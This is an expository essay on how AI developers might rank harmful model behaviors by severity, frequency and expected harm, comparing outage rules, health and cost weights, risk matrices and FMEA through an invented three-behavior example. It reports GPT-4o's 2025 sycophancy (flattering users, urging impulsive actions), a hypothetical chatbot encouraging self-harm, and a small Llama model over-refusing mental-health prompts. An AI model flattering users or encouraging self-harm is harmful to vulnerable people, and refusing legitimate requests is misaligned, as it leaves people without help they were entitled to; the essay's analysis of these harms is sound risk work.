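# Weighing severity against frequency when ranking harmful AI behaviors for response

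## What is being ranked, and the terms used

After a company releases an AI model to the public, it keeps learning about the model's behavior from user complaints, its own monitoring and outside researchers. At some point it knows of several behaviors that harm people and does not have enough staff to work on all of them at once. It must decide which behavior engineers should work on first, whether any of them warrants a rollback (a return to an earlier version of the model), and whether to warn the public.

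Ranking these behaviors is difficult because one may occur in a large share of conversations and do slight damage each time, while another almost never occurs but can lead to someone's death. Software companies have ranked failures for decades, and their method is the obvious one to borrow.

### Severity levels for software outages

*Understanding incident severity levels*, a guide from the software-tool maker Atlassian, classes the worst failures as SEV 1, such as a service that is down for all customers or a loss of customer data. A service that is down for only some customers is SEV 2, and a minor inconvenience is SEV 3. The level determines when engineers respond: an on-call engineer handles SEV 1 and SEV 2 incidents at any hour, but SEV 3 incidents are left until the working day. Under *Incident Management*, a handbook page from the code-hosting company GitLab, engineers likewise leave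 the two lowest severities until the working week, but if small incidents keep forcing weekend work, they combine them into one of higher severity.

Regulators express the same idea in numbers. Under the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), a rule for US communications providers, the size of an outage is its length in minutes multiplied by the number of users it potentially affects. Providers must report any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes, such as a 30-minute outage that potentially affects 30,000 users. *Telecom Security Incidents*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, uses a similar measure in user-hours. Under an EU regulation of October 2024, a cloud service incident is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if access is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's users in the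 Union or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. Thresholds like these are escalation triggers, stated conditions that send an incident to a higher level of response.

The arithmetic assumes that every user's lost minute is about equally bad. This is roughly true for telephones and file storage, but not for emergency calls, so the FCC made an exception for them. If a routing system loses its capacity to process 911 calls for at least 30 minutes, the provider must report it, however few people are affected.

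### When the service is up and its answers do the harm

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

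ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users during the GPT‑4o sycophancy episode, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The service stayed up throughout, so the episode scores zero when measured in lost user-minutes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's account reminded him of a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was an "AI personality bug".

Some of the mismatch is technical. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, points out that a bad answer goes out with the same success status as a good one, so the system raises no alarm by itself. A single packet can show whether a network path carries traffic, but a model's answers get worse gradually, and an observer may need many of them to notice the change. Even then, someone has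 to judge whether the change is a fault, since a rise in refusals could be the intended result of a new policy.

The same kind of error can do very different amounts of harm. Guidance from Microsoft's security team contrasts a model that gives wrong medical information with one that gets trivia wrong. The usual security categories (confidentiality, integrity and availability) do not separate the two, and for AI incidents Microsoft gives more weight to who is affected and how. When harms differ this much, the share of users affected is no longer a usable measure of the damage. Atlassian's guide gives the example of a bug that crashes an app for 0.05% of users, which might reasonably wait behind problems with wider impact. That delay is sensible for a crash but would be strange for a chatbot that encouraged suicide in the same proportion of its users.

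Unlike outages, many harmful behaviors also have no distinct beginning or end. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested escalation criteria on ten real and constructed AI incidents and had difficulty applying them to what they call standing conditions, which are continuing, low-level harms across a large population, with no clear onset and no single event to isolate. If the presence of harm is the trigger, a standing condition sets it off permanently, making it meaningless. If developers exempt such conditions, they miss the harm altogether. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, finds the same difficulty in incident databases, which cannot easily capture, for example, how AI companions affect human relationships.

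The item to rank is a behavior, meaning a tendency of the model that produces harm at some rate for as long as the model runs. An incident is a single event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes much the same distinction between issues, which are conditions of a system, and incidents, which are events that did or could have caused harm. The behavior introduced by the GPT-4o update had an unusually clear start date.

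### The terms, and an invented example

*Severity* is how bad one occurrence of a harm is for the person who suffers it, regardless of how many people are affected. But Atlassian's levels combine how bad a harm is with how many people it affects, and some human rights documents also count the number of people affected as part of severity. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, list severity and spread as separate dimensions that they planned to add to their scheme for classifying AI harms.

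*Rate* is the share of conversations in which a behavior causes the harm, and *volume* is the number of conversations in a given period. Multiplying them gives the *frequency*, the number of times the behavior causes the harm in that period:

frequency = rate × volume

A rate can sound negligible until someone does this multiplication. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. That is around 500,000 people. (The figure describes the state of the users, and does not show that the chatbot caused it.)

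A *severity weight* is the number of occurrences of a mild reference harm that count as much as one occurrence of a given harm. The reference harm has a weight of 1. People assign severity weights by judgement rather than measurement, and they disagree about whether any such number exists for the gravest harms.

The following example is invented, including the rates and the weights. A chatbot has 100 million conversations a week, and its developer has found three harmful behaviors.

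| Behavior | Harm each time | Rate | Frequency (per week) | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattery | A slightly worse decision | 1 in 50 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| B: wrong medical advice | A passing illness | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C: encouraging self-harm | Harm to a person in crisis | 1 in 20 million | 5 | 300,000 |

For simplicity, suppose each occurrence in a week affects a different person and the rates hold steady until the developer acts. Under these weights, the developer treats one of B's illnesses as being as bad as 1,000 of A's slightly worse decisions, and one occurrence of C as being as bad as 300,000 of those decisions.

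Sorting these by the share of conversations affected puts A first, then B, then C, and sorting by severity reverses that order. A team that sorted by share might never open a ticket for C, since Atlassian's crash, which affects 0.05% of users, is 10,000 times as common.

### Harm that occurred and harm that could have occurred

Severity can refer to the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that fails to recognize a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near-miss. If the crossing is empty, nobody was in danger, but the fault could plausibly injure someone on another day, so they still classify it as a harm issue. A developer who rated only the outcome would give the same fault three different priorities.

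The harm an incident causes can differ widely from the harm it could have caused. In one case Gomez and colleagues examined, a security hole exposed the database of a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). On a five-point scale, they rated the harm that had occurred at 2 to 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5. Outage rules already partly account for potential harm. The European Union's regulation covers incidents that have caused a death and those "capable of causing" one. The FCC chose to count the users an outage potentially affects, and rejected a proposal to count blocked calls because it would have left out too many people.

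In the example, the weight of 300,000 for C is an average over the ways such a conversation can end, from no lasting effect to death. A team that rated C only by its worst plausible outcome would choose a higher number. Worst cases raise the rating of other behaviors too. A usually results in a slightly worse decision, but flattery could also encourage someone to give up a treatment they need, and OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy of the GPT-4o kind can raise mental health concerns. Almost any behavior could conceivably lead to a death, so a rating of potential harm needs some limit on what counts as plausible. Hoffmann and Frase ask for "a reasonable probability" that the harm could have occurred, which leaves much to the rater's judgement. It seems safest to record both the average and the worst-case rating, since readers can't tell from a single number which one the team meant.

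### How bad and how soon

A less severe problem sometimes needs fixing first. Atlassian distinguishes severity, which measures impact, from priority, which measures urgency. Its example is a typo in the headline of a company's homepage. The typo doesn't stop anyone from using the site, but the company may want it fixed within minutes.

With AI models, urgency depends largely on how much harm each day of delay adds and how much of it a quick measure could prevent. OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of its decision, ahead of the slower rollback. Microsoft applies filters and blocks within the first hour, searches more widely for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then makes a lasting fix to the model or to the classifiers (programs that screen its inputs and outputs). Suppose a filter could stop most cases of C by this evening, while A needs weeks of retraining. A developer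 might install the filter first even if it thought A was the worse problem overall, because doing so would barely delay work on A.

Different responses can go to different behaviors. A rollback removes only what the latest update introduced, so it doesn't help with a fault that the earlier version shares. A public notice helps most when users can still act on it. For example, someone who followed B's medical advice can see a doctor. Staff time is the scarcest of the three in most weeks, and an explicit ranking matters most for allocating it.

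### The rival rules

Ranking by expected harm means multiplying the frequency of each harm by its severity weight and adding up the results. On the invented figures, this puts A first, C second and B third. A risk matrix is a table with likelihood bands on one side and severity bands on the other, and each behavior takes the priority level of the cell it falls in. Under a severity-first rule, the team ranks by severity before it considers likelihood or frequency. Some people would give mild harms more weight when they reach a very large number of users. Others would add weight for irreversibility, the extent to which a harm can't be undone or compensated for.

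## Multiplying frequency by severity to get expected harm

The expected-harm rule gives priority to the behavior that does the most harm in total. Written as a formula, that total is:

expected harm = sum, over the harms a behavior causes, of (frequency × severity weight)

"Expected" comes from probability theory, where it means an average over the possible outcomes. The frequency is a forecast because nobody knows exactly how many people a behavior will hurt next week.

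In the invented example, A's weekly total is 2.0 million (2,000,000 × 1), C's is 1.5 million (5 × 300,000), and B's is 1.0 million (1,000 × 1,000).

### The case for adding up harms

Under this rule, two people who suffer the same harm each add the same amount to the total, whoever they are and however many others were hurt that week. Users who didn't know which of the 100 million conversations would be theirs would have a reason to favor the rule. The expected harm per conversation is 0.02 from A, 0.015 from C and 0.01 from B, so removing A would reduce their expected harm the most.

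Multiplying frequency by severity also keeps a developer's choices consistent. Suppose that on Monday a team can prevent either one occurrence of C or 300 of B's illnesses, and it prevents C. On Tuesday it can prevent either one occurrence of C or 100 illnesses, and it prevents the illnesses. Over the two days it has prevented one C and 100 illnesses, but the opposite choices would have prevented one C and 300 illnesses. The team let 200 more people fall ill for no benefit because it valued C at more than 300 illnesses on Monday and fewer than 100 on Tuesday, which a fixed set of weights would not allow.

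Finally, the arithmetic makes its assumptions explicit. Colleagues have little to argue with when a manager says that C "feels more urgent", but if the manager says that one occurrence of C is as bad as 300,000 slightly worse decisions, colleagues can say that the number is too high, replace it and see whether the order changes.

Some philosophers object to adding harms together, arguing that no number of slight harms can outweigh a grave one. A total also doesn't show whether the harm falls mostly on a few vulnerable users.

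### One weight can decide the order

C happens five times a week, so it ranks above A if its weight is over 400,000 (2,000,000 ÷ 5) and below B if its weight is under 200,000.

| Weight of one occurrence of C | C's weekly total | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200,000 | Below 1.0 million | A, B, C |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 1.0 to 2.0 million | A, C, B |
| Above 400,000 | Above 2.0 million | C, A, B |

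Doubling this number can therefore move C from last place to first. Better monitoring would make the frequency estimates more precise, but the developer still wouldn't know how many slightly worse decisions are as bad as one occurrence of C.

One response is to treat the numbers as rough. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Here, 1.5 million and 2.0 million fall in the same band, so A and C tie. The example's figures probably can't support a finer distinction, but the developer still has to choose between A and C.

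### Where severity weights come from

Health statisticians already score the severity of illness with a disability weight, which *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) defines as a value between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (equivalent to death). To get the burden of an illness, statisticians multiply its weight by how long it lasts. For a death, they count the years of life lost.

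A developer could convert these figures into severity weights. Influenza has a disability weight of 0.210 in one set of global figures, so a week of flu is equivalent to losing about a day and a half of healthy life. Someone who dies 50 years early loses about 18,000 days, or roughly 12,400 times as much.

The disability weights come from surveys. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes the method of the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide project to measure ill health. Researchers surveyed the public in nine countries and online, showing people pairs of health states, described plainly in 35 words or fewer, and asking which was healthier. The answers show how the states compare with one another, but not with death. To place the states on the scale from 0 to 1, the researchers also asked people to compare the benefits of programs that save lives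 with those of programs that prevent a disease.

A developer could put the same kind of trade-off question to users or a panel: is it better to prevent one occurrence of C or 400,000 of A? People seem to answer trade-offs less reliably than simple comparisons, though. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* found that survey participants gave much the same answers to the paired comparisons when asked again. But it took the link to death from the global study instead of asking its own trade-off questions, citing earlier evidence that web surveys yield poor answers to them. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a survey in four European countries, tried two ways of making that link. The comparison between mild and fatal outcomes matters most for ranking A against C, and it is also the hardest to measure.

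Different populations also give different weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people, whose weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. These weights correlated highly with the global ones, but for 55 of the 226 comparable conditions the two differed by more than a factor of two, which is the gap between first and last place in the invented example.

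No health survey lists "a slightly worse decision", but researchers have put other everyday nuisances on the health scale. *Quantifying the Impact of Mosquitoes on Quality of Life* asked New Jersey residents to recall an average summer day with mosquitoes in their yard, then say whether they would rather live through that day or a day with each of five conditions, including flu, a wrist fracture and severe hearing loss. Severe hearing loss has a weight of 0.032, so someone who would rather have the mosquitoes implicitly gives them a lower weight. The method should work for any harm that people can recognize in their own lives. Flattery is a difficult case, because users who made a worse decision after a chatbot praised their plan may not know it.

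Governments also assign weights in money. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

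The US Department of Transportation found that research could not provide a credible willingness-to-pay figure for every type of injury. It instead uses ratings of each injury's severity and duration, and expresses the result as a fraction of a death. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, gives 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one, so one death counts as much as about 333 minor injuries.

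The choice between a health scale and a money scale can change the ranking. Suppose B's passing illness is a week of flu. In the example, C has 300 times the weight of B, which fits the health figures if about 1 in 41 occurrences of C leads to a death 50 years early and the rest do no lasting harm. If the developer keeps that death rate but uses the regulator's ratio, with a minor injury standing in for B's illness, a death is only 333 times as bad as B. C's weight then falls from 300,000 to about 8,000, and its weekly total drops to about 40,000, far behind B's. A minor injury differs from a week of flu, but a developer who looked up "official" weights could easily end up with either figure.

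### Weights in AI research

AI researchers have begun to combine frequency and severity, usually with less explanation of their weights than health statisticians give.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training models to give as much help as is safe instead of simply refusing risky requests. To measure how bad the remaining failures were as well as how often they occurred, the researchers had a separate AI model grade each response. The grader was instructed to identify the type of harm, reason about its likelihood and potential severity, and then choose one of four levels: negligible, low, moderate or high. The instructions included no formula or numeric weights for combining likelihood and severity.

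The rough definitions of the levels don't settle every case. A response is negligible if the worst plausible harm is minor or if harm is extremely unlikely. It is high if the worst-case severity is high, or if a moderate or severe harm is very likely. A response that could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, but almost certainly won't, meets both definitions. Behavior C poses a similar problem, and the grader had to use its own judgement in such cases.

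Yuan and colleagues give no reason for their choice of cut-offs. The levels may still be good enough for comparing two models under the same grader. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking as moderate or high, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. To estimate expected harm, a developer would also need to know how often each model gives an unsafe answer, how many such questions users ask, and how much worse a high rating is than a low one.

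*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, measures frequency and severity separately. Its harm rate is the share of responses that are harmful, and its average harm severity is the mean score, out of 10, of only the harmful responses. Multiplying the two gives the average severity per response. This product is meaningful only if a harm that scores 10 is ten times as bad as one that scores 1, but many severity scales are ordinal and don't support that comparison. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) avoids this assumption by treating the five severity levels in an AI incident database as ordered groups and counting the incidents in each.

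Other work uses the level numbers as weights. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) evaluates an AI system for querying crash records. One test question is which ten counties had the worst crashes by injury severity. The reference answer gives a fatal crash 5 points and a crash with only property damage 1 point, then adds up the points by county. By FMCSA's figures, a fatal crash costs about $15.2 million and a crash without injuries about $49,000, a ratio of roughly 309 to 1. Because the reference answer uses a ratio of only 5 to 1, its scores mostly reflect how many crashes each county had.

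Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, used an even narrower range of weights to compare bias in eight language models. They gave a weight of 3 to uses where bias could do severe harm, such as medical decisions, hiring and mental health assessment. Education, recommendations and translation got a weight of 2, and news summaries and general-purpose chatbots a weight of 1. They explain the tiers at some length, considering whether people can reverse the harm, whether those affected are vulnerable and how quickly the harm follows. They give much less justification for the numbers. They write that 3:2:1 reflects the relative size of the consequences without ignoring milder harms, but they don't explain why a severe harm should count three times as much as a mild one instead of 30 or 300 times. They acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and invite users to change them.

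Mekky and colleagues report that weighting substantially changes the ranking of models. For example, GPT-4.1 scores 60.3 out of 100 without weights and 47.5 with them. But the unweighted average of the twelve scores they publish for GPT-4.1 is 48.6, and for Claude 4 it is 60.9 rather than the reported 76.3. Compared with a ranking by these plain averages, the weighted ranking only swaps two pairs of neighboring models and leaves GPT-4.1 fifth. The claimed effect seems to come mostly from how they calculated the unweighted score.

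Weights this close together can't change the result much. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) calculates the limit for a test of AI answers about building rules, which also used weights of 3, 2 and 1. The test's 150 questions had a total weight of 386. Even if every error fell on a life-safety question, with a weight of 3, the weighted error rate could be at most 3 × 150 ÷ 386, or about 1.17, times the ordinary one. In practice, the weights changed the error rate by about 4%.

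In the invented example, weights of 3, 2 and 1 would give A a total of 2,000,000, B 2,000 and C 15. The ranking would be severity-weighted in name, but frequency alone would determine the order.

HALF also leaves out how many people use each kind of application, so its score is a weighted average of fairness and not an estimate of harm.

A wider range of weights doesn't help if the severity ratings measure the wrong thing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents involving driverless cars and related systems between 2014 and 2025. It gave its four severity levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, modeled loosely on a scale for road injuries. The paper justifies these weights by saying that more severe incidents deserve proportionally more attention, which doesn't explain why the top weight is 50.

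Abraham and colleagues never used the top weight, because they rated no incidents as severe. They rated 33 as negligible, 39 as minor and three as substantial, so 96% fell into the two lowest levels. The number of incidents per month showed no significant trend. The weighted series rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). They conclude that the weighting had little power to distinguish between incidents.

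Much of this is because the ratings came from a database field for impact on national security, so the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 did not count as severe. But one of the three incidents rated substantial was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. If the two fatal crashes had each received a weight of 50, they would have made up more than a third of the weighted total for all 75 incidents.

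### Negligence law and the EU AI Act

The idea of weighing probability against severity is much older than AI. The US judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether a barge company was partly to blame for its own loss. Its barge, loaded with flour, had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while the attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how serious the resulting injury would be, and how burdensome it would be to take precautions. The owner is negligent if

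burden of precautions < probability of the accident × gravity of the injury

Hand didn't put any figures into this formula. He considered the short January days and the busy wartime harbor, and concluded that the company should have kept someone on board during working hours. He used the formula to decide which facts to look for, and weighed them by judgement.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Multiplying the two fits this definition, but a risk matrix fits it just as well. The definition has no counterpart to Hand's burden of precautions, since it describes how large a risk is and not what anyone should do about it.

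### Harm averted per week of work

A developer deciding where to send engineers needs that third quantity. The total harm from a behavior shows how much there is to gain from eliminating it completely, which is rarely possible in a week. What matters for this decision is how much harm the next week of work would prevent:

harm averted per week of work = expected harm × share of it the work removes ÷ weeks of work

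Suppose a week of retraining would cut A by 5%, while a week of building a filter for C would cut C by 80%. Retraining would avert 100,000 units of harm each week the model runs, and the filter would avert 1.2 million. The developer should start with C, although A does more harm in total.

This conclusion also depends much less on C's weight than the ranking by totals does. A week of work on C prevents four of its five weekly occurrences, so it prevents more harm than a week on A as long as one occurrence of C has a weight above 25,000, whereas C needs a weight above 400,000 to overtake A in total harm. Two people who disagree sharply about how bad C is could still agree to work on it first. The effort estimate has a similar margin, since the fix for C would have to take more than twelve weeks before A became the better choice.

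Another advantage of ranking by harm averted is that a week of engineering averts the same amount of harm however the team divides its list of behaviors, while the totals depend on that division. If the team recorded flattery about work and flattery about money as two behaviors with 1.0 million each, C would move to the top of a ranking by total harm even though the model hadn't changed.

The answer changes as work proceeds. After the first week, C still causes 300,000 units of harm, and the remaining cases may be the hardest for the filter to recognize. If another week would remove only a quarter of them, it would avert 75,000 units, and the engineers should move to A.

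A fix can also cause harm, which the developer has to subtract from the harm it prevents. In Mekky and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental health task, often when the prompt described the writer as a minor. A filter for C that behaved this way would turn away some of the people it was meant to protect, and a count of the dangerous replies it blocked would not include those people.

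## Risk matrices borrowed from safety engineering

Ranking by expected harm requires a frequency and a severity weight for every behavior. Engineers who assess a new aircraft or braking system often have neither, so they use a risk matrix, which needs only rough bands for each. AI researchers have begun to copy this method.

### The US military's matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), whose usual name is MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could result in death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, Marginal if it could cost someone a day of work, and Negligible if the injury would be slighter than that. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, with a further level for hazards that engineers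 have eliminated. Each combination has a risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level affects who must agree before anyone accepts the risk. For a High or Serious risk, that includes a representative of the equipment's users.

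The standard describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet, and which description is used matters a great deal for a chatbot. Across the whole service, behavior C harms five people a week. That frequency is at least Occasional, and since C can end in death, its risk level is High. B is Serious if the passing illness makes someone miss a day of work, and A is Medium, so the order is C, B, A.

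Now suppose the team treats each conversation as an item. Slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association, give example figures from an earlier edition of the standard, in which Probable means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, Remote means between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and Improbable means anything rarer. A's rate of 1 in 50 is then Probable, B's 1 in 100,000 is Remote, and C's 1 in 20 million is Improbable. All three behaviors are rated Medium. The fleet description seems right for a developer, which is responsible for everyone its model harms and not only for the average conversation.

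The Department of Defense doesn't rely on this matrix alone for software, on the grounds that engineers can't estimate from historical data how likely a software function is to fail. It replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. Software that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene gets the most thorough analysis and testing, and software that only informs a person's decision gets less. This makes sense before release. After release, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a week gives its developer plenty of data on frequency, so the reason for leaving out probability is much weaker.

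### Failure mode and effects analysis

Manufacturers use a related method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a part or production step could fail and gives each one three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how likely the fault is to slip past the checks. Teams traditionally multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

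Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures whose severity, occurrence and detection scores multiply to 240. The first scores 10, 8 and 3 and can kill a customer, while the second scores 3, 8 and 10 and is at worst a minor annoyance. To address this, the older method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

In 2019 the US car industry group AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number, the product of severity, occurrence and detection scores, with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). Gray (2019) explains in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that the old number weights the three factors equally and can't distinguish between combinations with the same product. For example, 21 combinations multiply to 80, including a severity of 10, occurrence of 4 and detection of 2, and a severity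 of 2, occurrence of 4 and detection of 10. The new table lists all 1,000 combinations and gives each a High, Medium or Low priority, with most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International introduced the same method in its engineering standard *J1739* (2021).

A table avoids arithmetic on scores that aren't suited to it. The severity scale in FMEA is ordinal, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that it also combines four different kinds of effect, from annoyances to safety failures. Someone still had to decide what priority each of the 1,000 combinations should get, but they could decide it directly instead of multiplying the scores.

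Krisper also asks whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. A more practical problem for a deployed chatbot is double counting. The frequencies in the invented example include only harm that got past every filter and reached users, so multiplying by a detection score would give the developer credit for its filters twice.

### The Veterans Affairs matrix

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs apply a matrix to events that have already happened. It has four severity bands and four probability bands, and each cell holds a score from 1 to 3. Staff score each event twice, once for the actual harm and once for the harm that could plausibly have occurred. If either score is 3, a team normally conducts a root-cause analysis to reconstruct what happened and why. Catastrophic harm scores 3 in every probability band, so a near-miss that could have killed a patient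 can get the same investigation as a death.

Behavior C would qualify for escalation the first time anyone reported it, but behavior A would not, because minor harm scores 1 even when it is frequent. The matrix only identifies which behaviors to escalate, so a developer with a dozen behaviors that score 3 would still need another way to rank them.

### Multiplying and adding band numbers

Many organizations number their bands and combine the numbers. Suppose the chatbot's developer sorts both frequency and severity weight into five bands, with each cutoff twenty times the previous one: under 20, 20 to 399, 400 to 7,999, 8,000 to 159,999, and 160,000 or more.

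| Behavior | Frequency band | Severity band | Multiplied | Added | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattery | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.0 million |
| B: wrong medical advice | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1.0 million |
| C: encouraging self-harm | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 million |

Multiplying puts B clearly first, although it does the least expected harm of the three. Adding produces a tie.

The reason is that a band number is a rough logarithm. Moving up one band means multiplying by 20, so the number records roughly how many times one has to multiply by 20 to reach the quantity. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

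log (frequency × severity weight) = log frequency + log severity weight

Adding the band numbers therefore gives a rough logarithm of expected harm. The three behaviors tie because their total expected harm differs by at most a factor of two, and the bands are too wide to show a difference that small.

Multiplying the band numbers means multiplying two logarithms, and the result doesn't correspond to any amount of harm. Multiplying also consistently favors behaviors that are middling on both counts over those that are extreme on one. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so 3 × 3 beats 2 × 4, which beats 1 × 5. The mistake can be much bigger than it is for B. A behavior with a frequency of 400 and a weight of 400 also scores 9, but its expected harm is 160,000, less than a twelfth of A's.

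Some engineers add ranks together. Krisper describes the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, where assessors rank severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales. The sum of the ranks determines how strict the development requirements are. In a borderline case, a difference of one rank can halve the development effort.

Others add the scores with unequal weights. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that scores each risk as 0.4 times the likelihood number plus 0.6 times the severity number, and complains that nobody explains the weights. On the logarithmic bands above, these weights would favor severity more strongly than they appear to. One step of severity would count as much as one and a half steps of frequency, so a harm twenty times as bad would rank level with one about ninety times as frequent. The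 tie would break in the order C, B, A. A developer might well want that result, but should know how strongly the formula favors severity.

### Cox's conditions for a sound matrix

The most influential critique of matrices is a mathematical one. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied how far a matrix's ratings can agree with the product of probability and severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, sets out his three conditions for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

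- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected harm than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a hazard that gets steadily worse can't jump from green to red without passing through another color.
- Consistent coloring: hazards with the same expected harm get the same color, at least where that color is red or green.

The last condition covers only the extremes because no grid can satisfy it everywhere. On a chart of probability against severity, hazards with equal expected harm lie along downward-sloping curves, which cut across the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells. As a result, neighboring cells always contain some hazards in the wrong order.

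These modest conditions are very restrictive. Every cell in the lowest-severity column and the lowest-probability row must be green, and no cell in the next column or row can be red. The conditions allow only one coloring of a three-color matrix with three or four bands on each side.

Under the theorem, the chatbot's behaviors A and C would both have to be green, because A is in the lowest severity band and C is in the lowest frequency band. A developer would then give its lowest priority to C, which can end in a death. The US military's matrix breaks this rule, since a Catastrophic hazard stays at Medium even when it is Improbable.

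The military's choice is easier to defend than it looks, because the proof requires the lowest bands to include zero. "Under 20 a week" includes behaviors that never happen, which do no harm however severe they would be. If the developer defines the lowest bands as 1 to 19, every behavior in C's cell has an expected harm of at least 160,000. The developer can then color that cell red without breaking weak consistency, as long as every behavior in a green cell has an expected harm below that figure. The developer would need a separate category for behaviors it has never observed.

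Other problems are harder to fix by redesigning the matrix. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. This is partly because of what he calls range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. In the five-band matrix, B's cell covers behaviors with expected harms from 160,000 to about 64 million.

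A matrix can also reverse the order of two hazards. Krisper retells an example of Cox's in which one leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another releases ten pounds once a week. Under an older edition of the military standard, the small leak would arguably rate Medium and the large one High. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. An assessor who judges the severity of each release separately misses this total, and could miss the total harm from flattery by judging each instance separately.

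### When the common harms are mild and the grave ones rare

Cox writes that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, because its ratings can then lead to worse decisions than picking at random.

A risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, each is split into a low and a high band at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is high in probability and low in severity, so it rates Medium. Its expected harm, probability times severity, is 0.035. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low in both and rates Low, but its expected harm is 0.14, four times as much. Every Medium hazard on this list has a lower expected harm than every Low one.

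The invented example fits the pattern, since its most frequent behavior is the mildest and its rarest is the gravest. There is also reason to expect the pattern in practice, because developers usually fix a behavior before release if testers find that it is both common and grave, and nobody bothers to list one that is both rare and trivial. The behaviors left to rank are mostly either common and mild or rare and grave.

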